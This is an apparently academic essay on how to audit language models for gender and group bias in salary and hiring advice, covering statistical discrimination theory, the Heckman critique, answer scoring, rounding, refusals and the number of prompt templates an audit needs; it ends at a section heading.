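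An added fact is a better test if it supplies missing information without determining the recommended salary. Years of experience can do this, because candidates with eight years' experience still earn very different salaries. A researcher could check that the recommendation rises with the stated experience and that repeated answers to the same prompt vary about as much as before. If the gap between groups then shrinks, the model's assumptions about experience probably contributed to it. If it doesn't, the cause may be a penalty against one group or an assumption about some other missing fact.

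Adamczyk, Mieleszczenko-Kowszewicz and colleagues (2026), in *Sociodemographic Biases in Educational Counselling by Large Language Models*, varied the amount of detail in smaller steps, though in advice about pupils rather than pay. They had six models, including GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast, act as a school counsellor and choose among four ranked answers. The pupil descriptions had nine levels of detail, from a bare label such as "low-income student" to grades, attendance and teachers' comments. For each label, the team measured how far the average rating differed from the average for "a student" with no label.

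The average absolute difference was 0.19 points on the four-point scale with vague descriptions and 0.07 with concrete measures. For labels of social class or income, it fell from 0.31 with the label alone to 0.08 with average grades. A grade average of 2.8 is relevant to whether to recommend university but does not determine the answer, so these results are better evidence of guessing than the salary anchors are.

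Even here, detail did not always help. The models were more likely to blame lack of effort for immigrant pupils' problems than for unlabelled pupils' problems when the description was positive but vague, and less likely when it gave average grades. DeepSeek's reasoning model still rated labelled pupils 0.29 points higher when given average grades. It favoured every racial group, including white pupils, so it may have reacted to the presence of a label, much as ChatGPT recommended higher salaries after any sentence about pronouns.

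### Whether a text predictor can have a taste

In Neumark's equation, γ is the gap that remains when the employer expects the same of both groups in everything he can't see. This definition also works for a model, and doesn't require it to like or dislike anyone. For a model, γ is how much the word "she" changes the recommended salary when the prompt leaves no relevant fact to guess.

A model could learn to suggest lower salaries for women from text in which lower salaries appear more often near women's names. If the women in that text also tend to have less experience, the model could learn to assume that a woman has less experience when the prompt doesn't say how much she has. Predicting the next word doesn't require the model to keep these associations separate, and a researcher can't tell from the salary figure which of them affected it. Adding facts to the prompt leaves the model less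 to guess, but no prompt can state every relevant fact, so the researcher can't be sure that the model has stopped guessing.

The model's guesses can also be wrong, and a pay gap caused by a wrong guess is easy to mistake for taste. Bohren, Haggag and colleagues (2019), in *Inaccurate Statistical Discrimination*, reviewed economists' empirical work on discrimination from 1990 to 2018 and found that fewer than 7% of papers considered inaccurate beliefs. Suppose women in some job have, on average, a year's less experience than men, worth $1,500, and a model recommends $4,000 less for women. A researcher who subtracts $1,500 and calls the other $2,500 a penalty has overlooked the possibility that the model overestimates the difference in experience. The fill-in-the-blank test would help because it estimates what the model assumes, and the researcher can compare that estimate with real statistics.

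A model's explanation of its answer is weaker evidence of what it assumed. Karvonen and Marks gave models anonymous résumés that mentioned an alumni network at either a historically black college, such as Howard, or a mostly white one, such as Georgetown. The models' decisions differed by college, but the models gave neutral-sounding reasons for them. GPT-4's remark about neighbourhoods shows that a model sometimes states its guess, but a model that makes no such remark may still have guessed.

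Karvonen and Marks also altered the models' internal calculations. A model represents text as long lists of numbers, and they used separate examples to find the patterns in these numbers that distinguish men from women and white people from black people. They then shifted the numbers to the midpoint between the groups. This usually reduced the gaps in interview rates to less than 1 percentage point, and always to less than 2.5. The result is strong evidence that the gaps depended on how the models represented race and sex. But it doesn't show whether the models were penalising a group or guessing at facts the prompt left out, because both would depend on that representation, so the intervention would remove either one. A more informative experiment would hold the model's internal estimate of experience fixed while leaving its representation of sex alone.

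Born and colleagues list several possible sources of the gaps they found: the original training text, later training on human feedback, hidden instructions from the developer and the way the model samples its answers. They suggest comparing versions of one model from different stages of training. That would help a developer find the cause, but a gap that first appears after training on human feedback could still be either a penalty or a new tendency to guess missing facts.

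Nobody can yet fully separate a model's guesses about a candidate from a penalty against her in its salary advice. The distinction matters most for choosing a remedy, because giving the model more information about her can correct a wrong guess but not a penalty.

### Short prompts and full résumés

Neumark expects statistical discrimination to matter less when applications are detailed. Researchers who want to get as close as possible to γ should therefore use full résumés. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) gave models detailed profiles, with school, degree, grades, previous employers, job titles and length of service. They asked each model, acting as a hiring manager, whether to invite the candidate to a phone interview. GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 2023, favoured men by 1.92 percentage points. Of the 12 newer models tested for gender bias, ten favoured women, by between 0.18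 and 5.80 points, and two showed no clear gap.

Born and colleagues also tested three of these newer models in their second experiment, with much less information about the candidate. Llama 3.3 70B favoured women in hiring, and GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash treated the sexes about equally, but all three recommended higher salary targets for men.

Missing facts may explain some of this contrast, but the tasks also differed: one experiment called for a hiring decision for an employer, and the other for a salary target for a candidate. Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo found that most of their models were more likely to hire women but offered them less money, given the same résumés. Changing the question can therefore reverse the direction of a gap even when the amount of detail stays the same.

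Testing with full résumés also doesn't measure the advice that many users get, because they type only two lines about a job offer. If the gap disappears when an auditor adds a full career history, this shows what advice a user could get by pasting in her résumé, but the gap remains for users who don't.

A researcher can keep the candidate and the question fixed, vary only the detail in the prompt (from the bare question to a full résumé), and report the gap in recommended salary at each level. The average gap across users then depends on how much detail they typically give. If the gap is $4,000 for bare questions and $1,000 with a résumé, and three quarters of users ask the bare question while the rest include a résumé, the average is $3,250. Only the companies that run the chatbots have good data on those shares.

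## How the answer is turned into an outcome that can be compared

The outcome in a correspondence study of hiring is whether an employer called back, while the outcome in an audit of salary advice is a sum of money. James Heckman and Peter Siegelman showed in 1993 that callbacks can mislead, because two groups may get different callback rates even if employers hold both to the same standard and expect the same of both on average. A salary figure largely avoids this problem, but an auditor can reintroduce it by the way she scores the answers. Language models also round their figures, decline some questions and surround their recommendations with text, so the auditor has to decide what counts as the answer.

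### How a hiring threshold distorts the gap

Suppose an employer calls back every applicant who scores above 0. The score is the quality of the résumé plus the value of whatever the résumé leaves out. The unstated part follows a bell curve with an average of 0 in both groups, but its standard deviation, which measures how far values typically lie from the average, is 1 in group A and 1.5 in group B. Heckman used the same two standard deviations in his own illustration.

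| Résumé quality | Group A | Group B, same standard | Group B, penalty of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 (weak) | 15.9% | 25.2% | 15.9% |
| 0 | 50.0% | 50.0% | 36.9% |
| +1 (strong) | 84.1% | 74.8% | 63.1% |

An applicant with a weak résumé gets a callback only if the unstated part is worth more than 1, and an applicant with a strong résumé misses out only if it is below −1. Values that high and values that low are both more common in group B. Employers who apply the same standard to everyone would therefore appear to favour group B by about 9 percentage points in a study with weak résumés, and group A by as much in a study with strong résumés.

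The same effect can hide a real penalty. If employers deduct 0.5 from everyone in group B, weak résumés from both groups get callbacks 15.9% of the time, and the researcher finds no discrimination.

Heckman complained that researchers rarely report how good their résumés are. Doing so would be hard because, as Neumark points out, they don't know how good the other applicants for the same jobs were, so they can't tell the direction of the bias.

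A fictitious applicant has no characteristics beyond those on the résumé, so every employer who sees the same two résumés should make the same choice between them. Neumark suggests two reasons why employers' choices vary. Some employers may care more than others about characteristics the résumé leaves out, or each may make their own guess about them, and these guesses vary more for the group in which those characteristics vary more.

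Whether such a gap is discrimination depends on the definition. Kline and Walters would count it because the callback rates differ. Neumark would rather remove it. He knows of no legal writing that treats assumptions about spread as discriminatory, and he regards the gap as a by-product of sending out résumés of nearly equal quality. Real applicants range from weak to strong, so a group's losses at one end of the range could be offset by gains at the other. But an applicant with a weak résumé might answer that she cares about her own chances, which do differ.

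### Neumark's correction

Qualifications make less difference to callbacks in the group with the wider spread. In the table, the same improvement in résumé quality raises group A's callback rate from 15.9% to 84.1%, but group B's only from 25.2% to 74.8%. Neumark uses this contrast to separate spread from penalty. He starts from two equations:

callback rate for group A = Φ[(βX₁ − c) / σ(A)]

callback rate for group B = Φ[(βX₁ − γ − c) / σ(B)]

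As in his model of a wage offer, X₁ stands for the stated qualifications, β for what they are worth and γ for the penalty. The employer's threshold is c, the spreads for the two groups are σ(A) and σ(B), and Φ is the share of a bell curve that lies below a given point. If all the résumés are equally good, a researcher who sees a low callback rate for group B can't tell whether γ or σ(B) caused it. To separate the two, she needs résumés of at least two levels of quality.

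In the figures with a penalty of 0.5, group A's rates of 15.9% and 84.1% correspond to −1 and +1 on a standard bell curve, which are 2 apart. Group B's rates of 15.9% and 63.1% correspond to −1 and +0.33, which are 1.33 apart. Since the same improvement moved group B two thirds as far, its spread must be 1.5 times as wide. Multiplying group B's points by 1.5 puts them on group A's scale, at −1.5 and +0.5. Both are 0.5 below group A's points, and this difference is the penalty.

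Statisticians call a model that turns scores into probabilities in this way a probit. A heteroskedastic probit lets the spread differ between groups, does the whole calculation at once, and can handle many qualifications.

The method depends on the assumption that employers value a qualification equally whichever group the applicant belongs to. This could fail if, say, white applicants tend to come from better schools, so that employers value a year of their schooling more. A researcher can reduce that problem by giving both groups addresses in the same school districts, but she can't rule out that employers discriminate especially against highly educated black applicants.

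If the résumés vary in several ways, the researcher can test the assumption. A wider spread should weaken the effect of every qualification in the same proportion. If experience counts for two thirds as much in group B's callbacks as in group A's, then honours and language skills should also count for two thirds as much. This is called an overidentification test because the data contain more ratios than the researcher needs to estimate one spread. The test can show that something is wrong, but it can't prove the assumption, since employers might undervalue all of a group's qualifications in the same proportion.

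### What the correction changes

Bertrand and Mullainathan found that better credentials helped black applicants less than white ones. Neumark's alternative explanation is that employers see a wider spread among black applicants. In an ordinary analysis, a black name lowers the callback rate by 3.0 percentage points. In the corrected analysis, the penalty alone lowers it by between 5.4 and 8.6 points, depending on the sample and the controls, while the wider spread raises it by between 2.8 and 6.2 points. If Neumark is right, the original comparison understated discrimination.

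The data pass the overidentification test, but the correction raises the standard error from about 0.6 points to about 4. None of Neumark's main analyses can rule out that the two spreads are equal. The evidence that employers penalised black names is strong with or without the correction, but there is only weak evidence that the penalty was larger than 3 points.

Neumark and Rich applied the method to ten studies of discrimination against minorities in which the applicants' qualifications varied. The four housing studies still showed discrimination. In the six hiring studies, just over half of the estimates fell to near zero, lost statistical significance or changed sign. Some of the lost significance may only reflect lower precision, but the changes are large enough to cast doubt on any hiring study that used résumés that were all of the same quality.

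The correction is relevant to age because careers diverge over time, so employers may see more variation among older applicants. For *Experimental Age Discrimination Evidence and the Heckman Critique* (2016), Neumark, Burn and Button sent about 7,000 applications from fictitious men aged either 29 to 31 or 64 to 66. The correction reduced the older men's estimated disadvantage from 4.4 points to 0.5 for retail sales jobs, but increased it from 2.8 points to 5.8 for security jobs.

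Neumark and colleagues write that the evidence of age discrimination in retail "disappears completely". That goes too far, because the margin of error around the 0.5-point estimate is almost 8 points in either direction. The method also relies on qualifications that affect callbacks, but hardly any did in the sales jobs.

### Why a salary figure avoids the problem

Spread matters to callbacks because the employer uses a cut-off. Suppose two groups have stated qualifications worth $100,000, and the unstated facts add or subtract $10,000 with equal probability in group A, and $15,000 in group B. An adviser who recommends what each candidate is worth will recommend $100,000 on average to both groups. An employer who calls back only candidates worth more than $112,000 will call back nobody from group A and half of group B. If the cut-off is $88,000, the employer will call back all of group A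 and half of group B.

Neumark makes this point about wage offers and notes that audits of price quotes for cars or repairs also face a simpler problem than hiring studies. If the salary figure rises linearly with the adviser's estimate of the candidate's worth, the spread of those estimates doesn't affect the average figure. The gap between the two groups' averages then combines only a penalty and any difference in what the adviser expects of the groups on average.

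However, an opening ask may not follow a straight line. A model might recommend the highest figure a candidate could plausibly justify, such as one that only a tenth of similar candidates are worth. If worth follows a bell curve with an average of $100,000, that figure is about $112,800 when the standard deviation is $10,000 and $119,200 when it is $15,000. The $6,400 gap would be a real difference in advice, but it would come from the difference in spread rather than from a penalty or a difference in averages.

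An auditor can also reintroduce a cut-off when she summarises the answers. Gerszberg and colleagues charted the share of each gender's salaries that were above the mean, and subtracted one share from the other. Suppose nine men are offered $101,000 and one $91,000, while nine women are offered $99,000 and one $109,000. Both groups average $100,000, but 90% of the men and 10% of the women are above that mean, so the chart would show a gap of 80 percentage points.

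An average that ignores the direction of each difference can also show a gap when neither group does better overall. *RupeeBias* (Nair, Talaviya and colleagues, 2026) gave nine models 39,150 prompts about pay and prices in India's technology sector, varying one attribute at a time, such as caste, religion or disability. Figures for otherwise identical prompts differed by 20.2% on average, regardless of direction. But if one group gets $100 and another $110 for one prompt, and the reverse for the next, this measure gives an average difference of 9.5%, although both groups average $105.

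The 20.2% therefore measures how much the figures change with identity, but not which identities get lower ones. Nair and colleagues also tested whether the same identities ranked high or low across prompts, which does address that question. They set the temperature to 0 to reduce chance variation, which would inflate any measure that ignores direction.

### Rounding to the nearest $5,000

Geiger and colleagues found that ChatGPT tended to recommend salaries in steps of $5,000. If a model rounds an underlying figure to the nearest step, $137,000 becomes $135,000 and $138,000 becomes $140,000, so a difference of $1,000 becomes one of $5,000. But $138,000 and $142,000 both become $140,000, so a difference of $4,000 disappears.

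Averaging over many candidates largely solves the rounding problem. Suppose a model rounds its answers in $5,000 steps, its unrounded figure is always $1,000 higher for the man, and the unrounded figures are spread evenly between steps. The answers will differ by $5,000 in one pair out of five and match in the other four, so the average gap is the correct $1,000. With a single candidate at temperature 0, there is nothing to average, and the measured gap could be either zero or $5,000.

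The median, the middle answer when all are put in order, is much more sensitive to the steps than the mean is. With GPT-4o, the median recommendation to candidates was $140,000 for "he" and $135,000 for "she", while the means differed by only $809. In an invented example with 100 answers for each pronoun, 61 of the answers for "he" and 45 of those for "she" are $140,000, and the rest are $135,000. The means differ by $800, but the medians differ by $5,000 because $140,000 makes up more than half of the answers for "he" and fewer than half of those for "she".

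Comparing medians can also miss a difference. For candidates' prompts, the January 2024 version of GPT-3.5 advised the same median salary whichever pronouns the candidate stated, or if the candidate stated none, but the mean salaries differed by up to $3,936.

The mean is the better measure of the group gap, but no user receives advice that is $809 lower. If every change were a single $5,000 step, a mean gap of $809 would imply that about 16 answers in 100 were lower for "she" and the other 84 were the same. An auditor should therefore publish the share of answers at each figure alongside the mean. Reporting the shares also avoids assuming that the model computes an exact figure and then rounds it. The model may instead choose between "$135,000" and "$140,000", with probabilities that depend on the pronoun.

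### Refusals, ranges and misread figures

Geiger and colleagues used a program to search each answer for dollar amounts. If the program found several, it averaged them. If it found none, the researchers counted the answer as a refusal and dropped it.

Dropping refusals can create a gap in average salary advice. Suppose a model is equally likely to recommend $100,000 or $120,000, whatever the candidate's sex. Out of 100 prompts about women, it declines to answer 20 of the 50 for which it would have said $120,000. The remaining 80 answers average $107,500, while the 100 answers about men average $110,000. The auditor reports a gap of $2,500, which comes entirely from the missing answers. The model did treat women differently, but by refusing to answer some of the prompts about them, so the auditor should report a difference in refusals.

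Refusals were rare in the ChatGPT audit. The three newer versions declined at most 3 of 49,400 prompts in either voice. The June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 declined 2.8% of candidates' prompts and 0.5% of employers'. Even 2.8% can matter when the gap is small. Suppose the missing answers for one sex would have averaged $20,000 less than the rest, while those for the other sex would have matched the rest. Including them would change that version's $847 gap by about $560. This is an extreme case, but an auditor can easily do the same calculation for each group and publish it with the refusal rates.

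Averaging all the amounts in an answer is riskier. Geiger and colleagues give the example of an answer that suggests $90,000 to $110,000, which their program recorded as $100,000, though a candidate might well open at the top of that range. If an answer says that similar jobs pay $95,000 to $115,000 and recommends opening at $120,000, the average of the three amounts is $110,000. If the model mentions what similar jobs pay more often for women, the program will find a gap even when the model recommends the same opening ask to everyone.

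The rule affected answers to candidates far more than answers to employers. About 64% of the June 2023 version's answers to candidates were longer than 100 bytes (roughly 100 characters), compared with 8% of its answers to employers. The gap between the two voices for that version may therefore partly reflect how the program read long answers.

Born and colleagues avoided this by asking for a target and a range separately. Their results show how much the choice of figure can matter. Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended higher targets and wider ranges for men. If it centred the ranges on the targets, its $15,915 gender gap in targets would correspond to a gap of about $19,400 at the top of the range and $12,500 at the bottom.

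A program can also misread a figure because of its format. *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought* (2026) reports that one model usually gave its answer without the box that the prompt had asked for, so a strict rule that looked only in the box measured whether the model followed the format. Another model left the box empty in 20% of its replies in one condition.

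The equivalent risk in a salary audit is that a poorly written program would record an answer such as "$120k" as $120. If it did this for seven out of 1,000 answers about women and none about men, it would produce a gap of about $840, more than the $809 gap for GPT-4o. To prevent this, the auditor can have the program flag implausible amounts, and then correct them without knowing which group each answer belongs to.

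### Forced formats and natural answers

Many of these problems disappear if the prompt requires a single number. Geiger and colleagues told the model to give a specific dollar value and not to discuss its reasons. Without such an instruction, a model may not commit to an answer. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026), which examined models' advice in everyday dilemmas, found that most models often replied that both options were possible unless the prompt made them choose. Even then, in 4% of cases, a second model that read the answers could not tell which option the first had chosen.

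But few job seekers ask a chatbot to leave out its explanation, and the format may change the advice. Studies of models' opinions and values have reached different conclusions about the effect of format. *GYROval* (2026), a test of models' cultural values, cites one study in which choices from a fixed list looked almost random after correction for the order and labels of the options. Another found stronger cultural effects without a fixed list, and a third found similar answers in both formats. *One Token Away from Collapse* (2026) reports that models gave worse answers when they obeyed even trivial restrictions, such as a ban on commas.

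None of this research measured gaps in salary advice. A format changes the gap only if it affects the answers for men and women differently. For example, a model that explains its reasoning before giving a figure could mention that employers may resent women who bargain hard, and then suggest a lower figure for a woman. Giving the same model the same matched prompts in both formats would test this. Born and colleagues changed more than the format between their two experiments, so the effect of format alone is still unknown.

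A sensible compromise is to let the model answer freely and then ask it, in the same conversation, to state the opening salary request it recommends as a single number. This produces a clear figure after the model has given the kind of answer a user would see.

Open answers can also reveal things the auditor did not think to ask about. Born and colleagues' childcare finding, for example, came from open questions. *Too Open for Opinion?* (2025) makes this case for research that uses models to simulate people's opinions, arguing that free text captures minority views and patterns of reasoning.

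Scoring then becomes the difficulty, because models that judge other models' answers can be biased and inconsistent, as *Improving Cross-Format Robustness in Language Models with Multi-Format Training* (2026) points out. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) got results close to human judgement by having a model compare each free answer with a correct one. Salary advice has no correct figure, but an auditor doesn't need one to establish which figure an answer recommends. She can ask people to read a few hundred answers and note the recommended figures, then check whether the program extracted the same ones.

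### Turning free text into data

Advice about what else to negotiate is harder to compare. *Causal Inference on Outcomes Learned from Text* (2025) explains that an experimenter can't simply subtract one set of documents from another, as she can with two groups' average salaries. She first has to turn each document into numbers, for example by recording whether it mentions parental leave. The rules for doing this are called a codebook.

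A researcher can write the codebook in advance or derive it from the answers. *Causal Inference with Unstructured Outcomes* (2026) reviews methods of both kinds, including some that ask a language model to describe how the texts of the two groups differ. Such methods can find themes nobody expected, but a search through hundreds of possible themes will turn up some that differ between the groups by chance, so the researcher should look for themes in one set of answers and count them in a separate set.

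The two experiments by Born and colleagues followed this pattern. The first produced 139,151 terms from 6,000 answers, or about 23 per answer. The team used software and manual checks to sort the terms into categories, then used the categories to make the list of 25 items that models ranked in the second experiment. Because the second experiment collected new answers, the differences in those answers can't be an accident of how the team built the list.

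Born and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed list limits the advice a model can give, so an item that models would suggest mainly to one sex won't show up unless it is on the list. Ranks also depend on one another. If a model moves remote work from tenth place to first for women and changes nothing else, the nine items that were above it each drop one place and appear to be higher priorities for men. Some of the 14 items that ranked higher for men in the experiment may therefore have done so only because remote work and parental leave ranked higher for women. Asking models to rate each item separately would avoid this.

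Whoever applies the codebook should not know the candidate's group. A coder might classify "ask for flexibility" as advice about family life if the candidate has a woman's name, but as a bargaining tactic if the candidate is a man. The auditor can replace names and pronouns with neutral terms and shuffle the answers before coding, and should do the same if a language model does the coding. Some answers will still reveal the group, for example by mentioning maternity leave. To check whether this affects the results, the auditor can ask coders to guess each candidate's sex, then repeat the analysis without the answers where they were sure of their guess.

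Words that a model repeats from the prompt can also distort the coding. Keita and colleagues counted adjectives in the short recommendations that models wrote for job candidates. Recommendations for women contained more words for warmth and fewer for agency, meaning qualities such as decisiveness, than those for men. But the difference shrank sharply when the team excluded the stereotyped words it had put in the résumés, so much of the apparent stereotyping was repetition of the prompt. An auditor should therefore exclude words that appear in only one version of the prompt from the count, or keep them out of the prompts.

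### Many outcomes from one answer

A single answer can contain a target, a range, a list of priorities and a warning about asking for too much. Each is a separate outcome, and different outcomes sometimes favour different groups. In another experiment, Sorokovikova and colleagues asked models to mark male and female users' answers to exam questions. Wherever the difference was significant, the models marked women's answers correct more often, including when the answers were wrong, though their salary advice often favoured men.

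Keita and colleagues had models estimate a salary, recommend ten jobs and write a recommendation from the same résumé. They measured the overlap between two job lists as the number of jobs on both divided by the number on either. When GPT-4o-mini acted as an ordinary recruiter, the top five jobs for the male and female versions of the résumé had an average overlap of 0.372, or between two and three shared jobs. A model can also produce different lists from the same prompt, so the team repeated some prompts exactly. The overlap between the sexes would be evidence of a gender effect only if it were lower than the overlap between repetitions.

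With so many outcomes, an auditor who looks only for significant differences will probably find one. If a model treats men and women alike on 20 independent outcomes, there is a 64% chance that at least one will show a significant difference at the usual 5% level. She should name the main outcome before collecting the answers and define it precisely, for instance as the first amount the candidate is advised to request. Where several definitions are reasonable, she can report the gap under each. Keita and colleagues estimated the salary gap in 48 ways, and the advantage for men persisted.

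## How many employers, models, prompts and repeated answers an audit needs

A correspondence study contacts many employers a few times each, while a salary-advice audit questions a few models thousands of times. In the three experiments that Kline and Walters reanalysed, researchers sent four or eight applications to each of 1,112, 2,305 and 802 vacancies. In their larger experiment, Born and colleagues questioned four models 20,000 times each. Both methods produce thousands of replies, but another reply from the same model adds much less information than a reply from a new employer.

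### What each sample represents

Kline and Walters treat the vacancies in a study as a random sample from a larger population of jobs. The average gap then also applies to employers in that population whom the researchers never contacted. The population is always narrower than the whole labour market. Bertrand and Mullainathan sampled newspaper advertisements for sales and office jobs in two cities. Kline and colleagues sampled entry-level jobs at very large companies, and suggest that such companies may be less biased than the employers in earlier studies.

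Ten thousand answers from GPT-4o to one prompt show how GPT-4o answers that prompt with those settings at that time, but they show little about how it answers other prompts and nothing about Claude. An audit of one model can still be useful, because one model can advise millions of people, whereas one employer fills a few vacancies. Using only one prompt is a more serious limitation, because those people phrase the question in different ways.

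In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) calculates the margin of error by treating prompts as a random sample of the wordings a researcher might have used, but models as fixed, because researchers usually choose them deliberately. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a report by Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) for NIST, the US standards agency, similarly separates a model's accuracy on a fixed test from its accuracy on the wider range of questions that the test represents.

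An audit can estimate the gap in a model's salary advice for one prompt or across many possible wordings. A company whose negotiation coach always sends the model the same template needs only the gap for that template. A researcher who writes that GPT-4o advises women to ask for less is also making a claim about wordings she has not tried, so her margin of error should include the variation between wordings.

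### When applications affect one another

In correspondence studies, researchers usually send several applications to the same vacancy, so there is a risk of interference, where one applicant's group signal affects the reply to another.

*Do Comparisons of Fictional Applicants Measure Discrimination When Search Externalities are Present?* (Phillips, 2019) pooled data from several experiments and found that applicants got more callbacks when they happened to compete against better fictitious applicants. A strong rival can take the last interview slot, but an employer may also judge the whole pool by the applications in it. In a 2017 version of the paper, Phillips gives the example of an employer who distrusts applicants from a certain neighbourhood, receives several, and advertises the job again elsewhere, so that everyone who had applied loses the chance of an interview.

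This distorts the results of the usual balanced design. If a vacancy receives two applications with black names and two with white names, each black applicant competes against one black applicant and each white applicant competes against two. Suppose a black name lowers the applicant's own chance of a callback by 4 percentage points and everyone else's by half a point. Black applicants then lose 4.5 points in total and white applicants lose 1 point, so the measured gap is 3.5 points instead of 4. Under one set of assumptions, Phillips estimates that correcting for the applicant pool raises measured discrimination by 30% on average.

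The experiment in which Kline and Walters found no significant interference may have been too small to detect it. Their estimate for the effect of competing against more black names was slightly negative, as Phillips's results would predict. Researchers can avoid interference by sending one application per vacancy, as three of the four housing studies that Neumark and Rich reanalysed did. If they need several replies from each employer, they can randomise each applicant's race independently, so that black and white applicants face the same competition on average.

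If an audit asks about both candidates in one conversation, or from an account with memory, the first answer can influence the second. Separate calls to the model avoid this. A model that has just advised a man to ask for $140,000 may repeat the figure for an otherwise identical woman to be consistent with its first answer. The audit would then measure how the model compares two candidates, whereas a job seeker asks for advice about one.

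### Why more answers cannot replace more prompts

Suppose a model's answers to a salary prompt have a standard deviation of $15,000, and an auditor uses a single template to collect 10,000 answers for "he" and 10,000 for "she". The standard error of the gap between the two averages is 15,000 × √(2/10,000), or $212. A gap of $1,000 is nearly five standard errors from zero and looks decisive.

Now suppose the gap also varies across templates, with a standard deviation of $3,000. One wording might produce a gap of $4,000 in favour of men, and another a gap of $2,000 in favour of women. An auditor who uses one template has picked one of these gaps at random, and further draws only measure that gap more precisely. With T templates and m pairs of answers to each, the error is:

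standard error of the gap = √[3,000²/T + 2 × 15,000²/(T × m)]

Every design in the table uses the same 20,000 queries.

| Templates | Pairs of answers per template | Error from templates | Error from draws | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | $3,000 | $212 | $3,007 |
| 20 | 500 | $671 | $212 | $704 |
| 200 | 50 | $212 | $212 | $300 |
| 10,000 | 1 | $30 | $212 | $214 |

With one template, a $1,000 gap is a third of a standard error, so the average gap across wordings could easily be zero or favour women. Twenty templates are too few to establish a gap of that size, but 200 are enough.

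Survey statisticians measure this loss of information with the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of pairs of answers per template and ρ is the share of the variance that lies between templates. Here ρ is only about 2%, but 10,000 pairs of answers to one template have a design effect of almost 200, so they contain about as much information as 51 pairs that each use a different template.

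*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) tested this reasoning on school mathematics problems. When a model answered 100 problems from 100 templates, the standard deviation of its score across problem sets was 2.7 percentage points. When the 100 problems were ten variants of each of ten templates, it was 9.2 points. In that case, the usual 95% confidence interval, which ignores templates, contained the true score only 51% of the time.

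Names and occupations also add error. If the gap varies across occupations with a standard deviation of $2,500, an audit of three occupations has an error of $1,443 from this source, and adding templates does not reduce it. With 20 templates, and the 20 names per sex that gave an error of about $630 in the earlier example, the total error is about $1,730 if these sources are independent. Using 25 occupations cuts the total error to about $1,070 with no extra queries.

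### How much wording matters in practice

The $3,000 in the example is invented, and the true figure probably depends on the model and the question. *BiAxisBias* (2026) asked models whether they agreed with various statements, using five wordings with the same meaning. Each model's bias score varied by 5 to 14 percentage points across the wordings. Some of this was randomness, since asking the same question three times produced at least one changed answer in 6.3% of cases, compared with 10.5% for three different wordings. An auditor who tries each wording only once can't separate the effect of wording from randomness.

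Wording matters less in some tasks. Messing found that accuracy on a multiple-choice exam ranged only from 83.9% to 85.3% across four wordings. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) found that prompts explained 36% of the variation in the originality of models' answers, but only 4% of the variation in the number of ideas they produced.

These figures describe changes in answers or scores, but an audit of salary advice has to measure how wording changes the gap. A wording that raises everyone's figure by $5,000 leaves the gap unchanged. In the ChatGPT audit by Geiger and colleagues, the gaps from the candidate's and employer's prompts differed by $516 to $1,360 within the same version, but those prompts also took opposite sides of the negotiation. *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task* (2025) gives more direct evidence that wording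 can change measured bias. Models used gender-neutral pronouns more often when the prompt drew attention to gender or to the fact that it was a test.

New templates help only if they are really different. Twenty light paraphrases by one researcher may all share an unusual feature, such as an abrupt demand for a single number. Their gaps would then be similar, and the margin of error would look smaller than it is. Questions from real users, with personal details removed, would be a better source. But the templates must still ask for the same thing. Messing excluded a fifth wording of the exam because it didn't tell models to answer with a letter, and many responses were cut off before they reached an answer. Counting those responses as wrong would have raised the share of variance due to prompts from 2.7% to 70%.

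### What the significance tests cover

Sorokovikova and colleagues compared personas using the Mann-Whitney test, which checks whether one group's answers tend to rank higher than another's. Each test compared 30 answers for one persona with 30 for another, all from one template. A significant result is evidence that the model answers those two exact prompts differently, but not that the difference would persist with another wording.

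The team corrected for multiple comparisons in its general-knowledge experiment but reports no correction for the salary experiment. About 20 significant differences would be expected there by chance, and readers can't tell which of the 111 it found are real. The team also ran a Kruskal-Wallis test, which checks all the personas in a category at once. More than half of the combinations of field, seniority and category showed at least one difference, so chance is a poor explanation for the overall pattern, though it could still explain the difference between any particular pair of personas.

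A Bonferroni correction for 400 comparisons would lower the significance threshold from 0.05 to 0.000125. This would almost rule out false alarms, but with 30 answers per persona it would also miss many real differences. An audit meant to find problems for further investigation could instead limit the expected share of false alarms among its findings, as Kline and colleagues did when they identified discriminatory firms.

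Sorokovikova and colleagues propose the number of significant pairs as a possible measure of bias, but this number depends on how many answers the researcher collects. With 30 answers per persona, the test has about an 80% chance of detecting a difference of three quarters of a standard deviation. With 3,000, it would have the same chance of detecting a difference a tenth of that size. More answers from the same models would therefore almost certainly have produced more significant pairs. Reporting the average gap with its margin of error avoids this problem.

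Repeated answers to one question are not independent evidence about other questions. *evalci* (2026), which introduces software for comparing models, reports that standard errors can more than triple when researchers account for repeated sampling of the same item. Geiger and colleagues collected 12,350 answers per pronoun in each voice, with 13 answers for each of 950 combinations of university and subject. Their tests treated every answer as a separate observation.

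The correction might even make the gap more precise here. Every pronoun appeared with the same 950 combinations, so an auditor can calculate a gap within each combination and base the standard error on the spread of those 950 gaps. Comparing pronouns within combinations removes the large differences between subjects. But the result would still apply to only one template in each voice.

An auditor with many templates can likewise calculate one gap per template and estimate uncertainty from the spread of those gaps, which reflects both wording and chance. This method works poorly with few templates. In Qiu's experiment, intervals based on resampling ten templates contained the true score 85% of the time instead of the intended 95%. *GYROval* cites a standard minimum of about 50 clusters, which here means 50 templates.

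### Averaging over models

Born and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of $5,547 to $6,092 for the average gap across their four models. The interval is narrow because it covers only random variation in those models' answers. Born and colleagues warn that the average also depends on how the models are weighted. It would be about $3,800 if Claude Sonnet 4.6 counted for 10% of it instead of 25%, and about $10,500 if that model counted for 60%. To estimate the average effect on users, an auditor would have to weight each model by how many people ask it for salary advice.

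To generalise to all language models, an audit would have to treat these four as a sample. The standard error would then be about $3,400, so the average gap across all models could be zero. The agreement in direction is also weaker evidence than it seems, because if each model were equally likely to favour men or women, all four would agree one time in eight.

### Versions, settings and consumer apps

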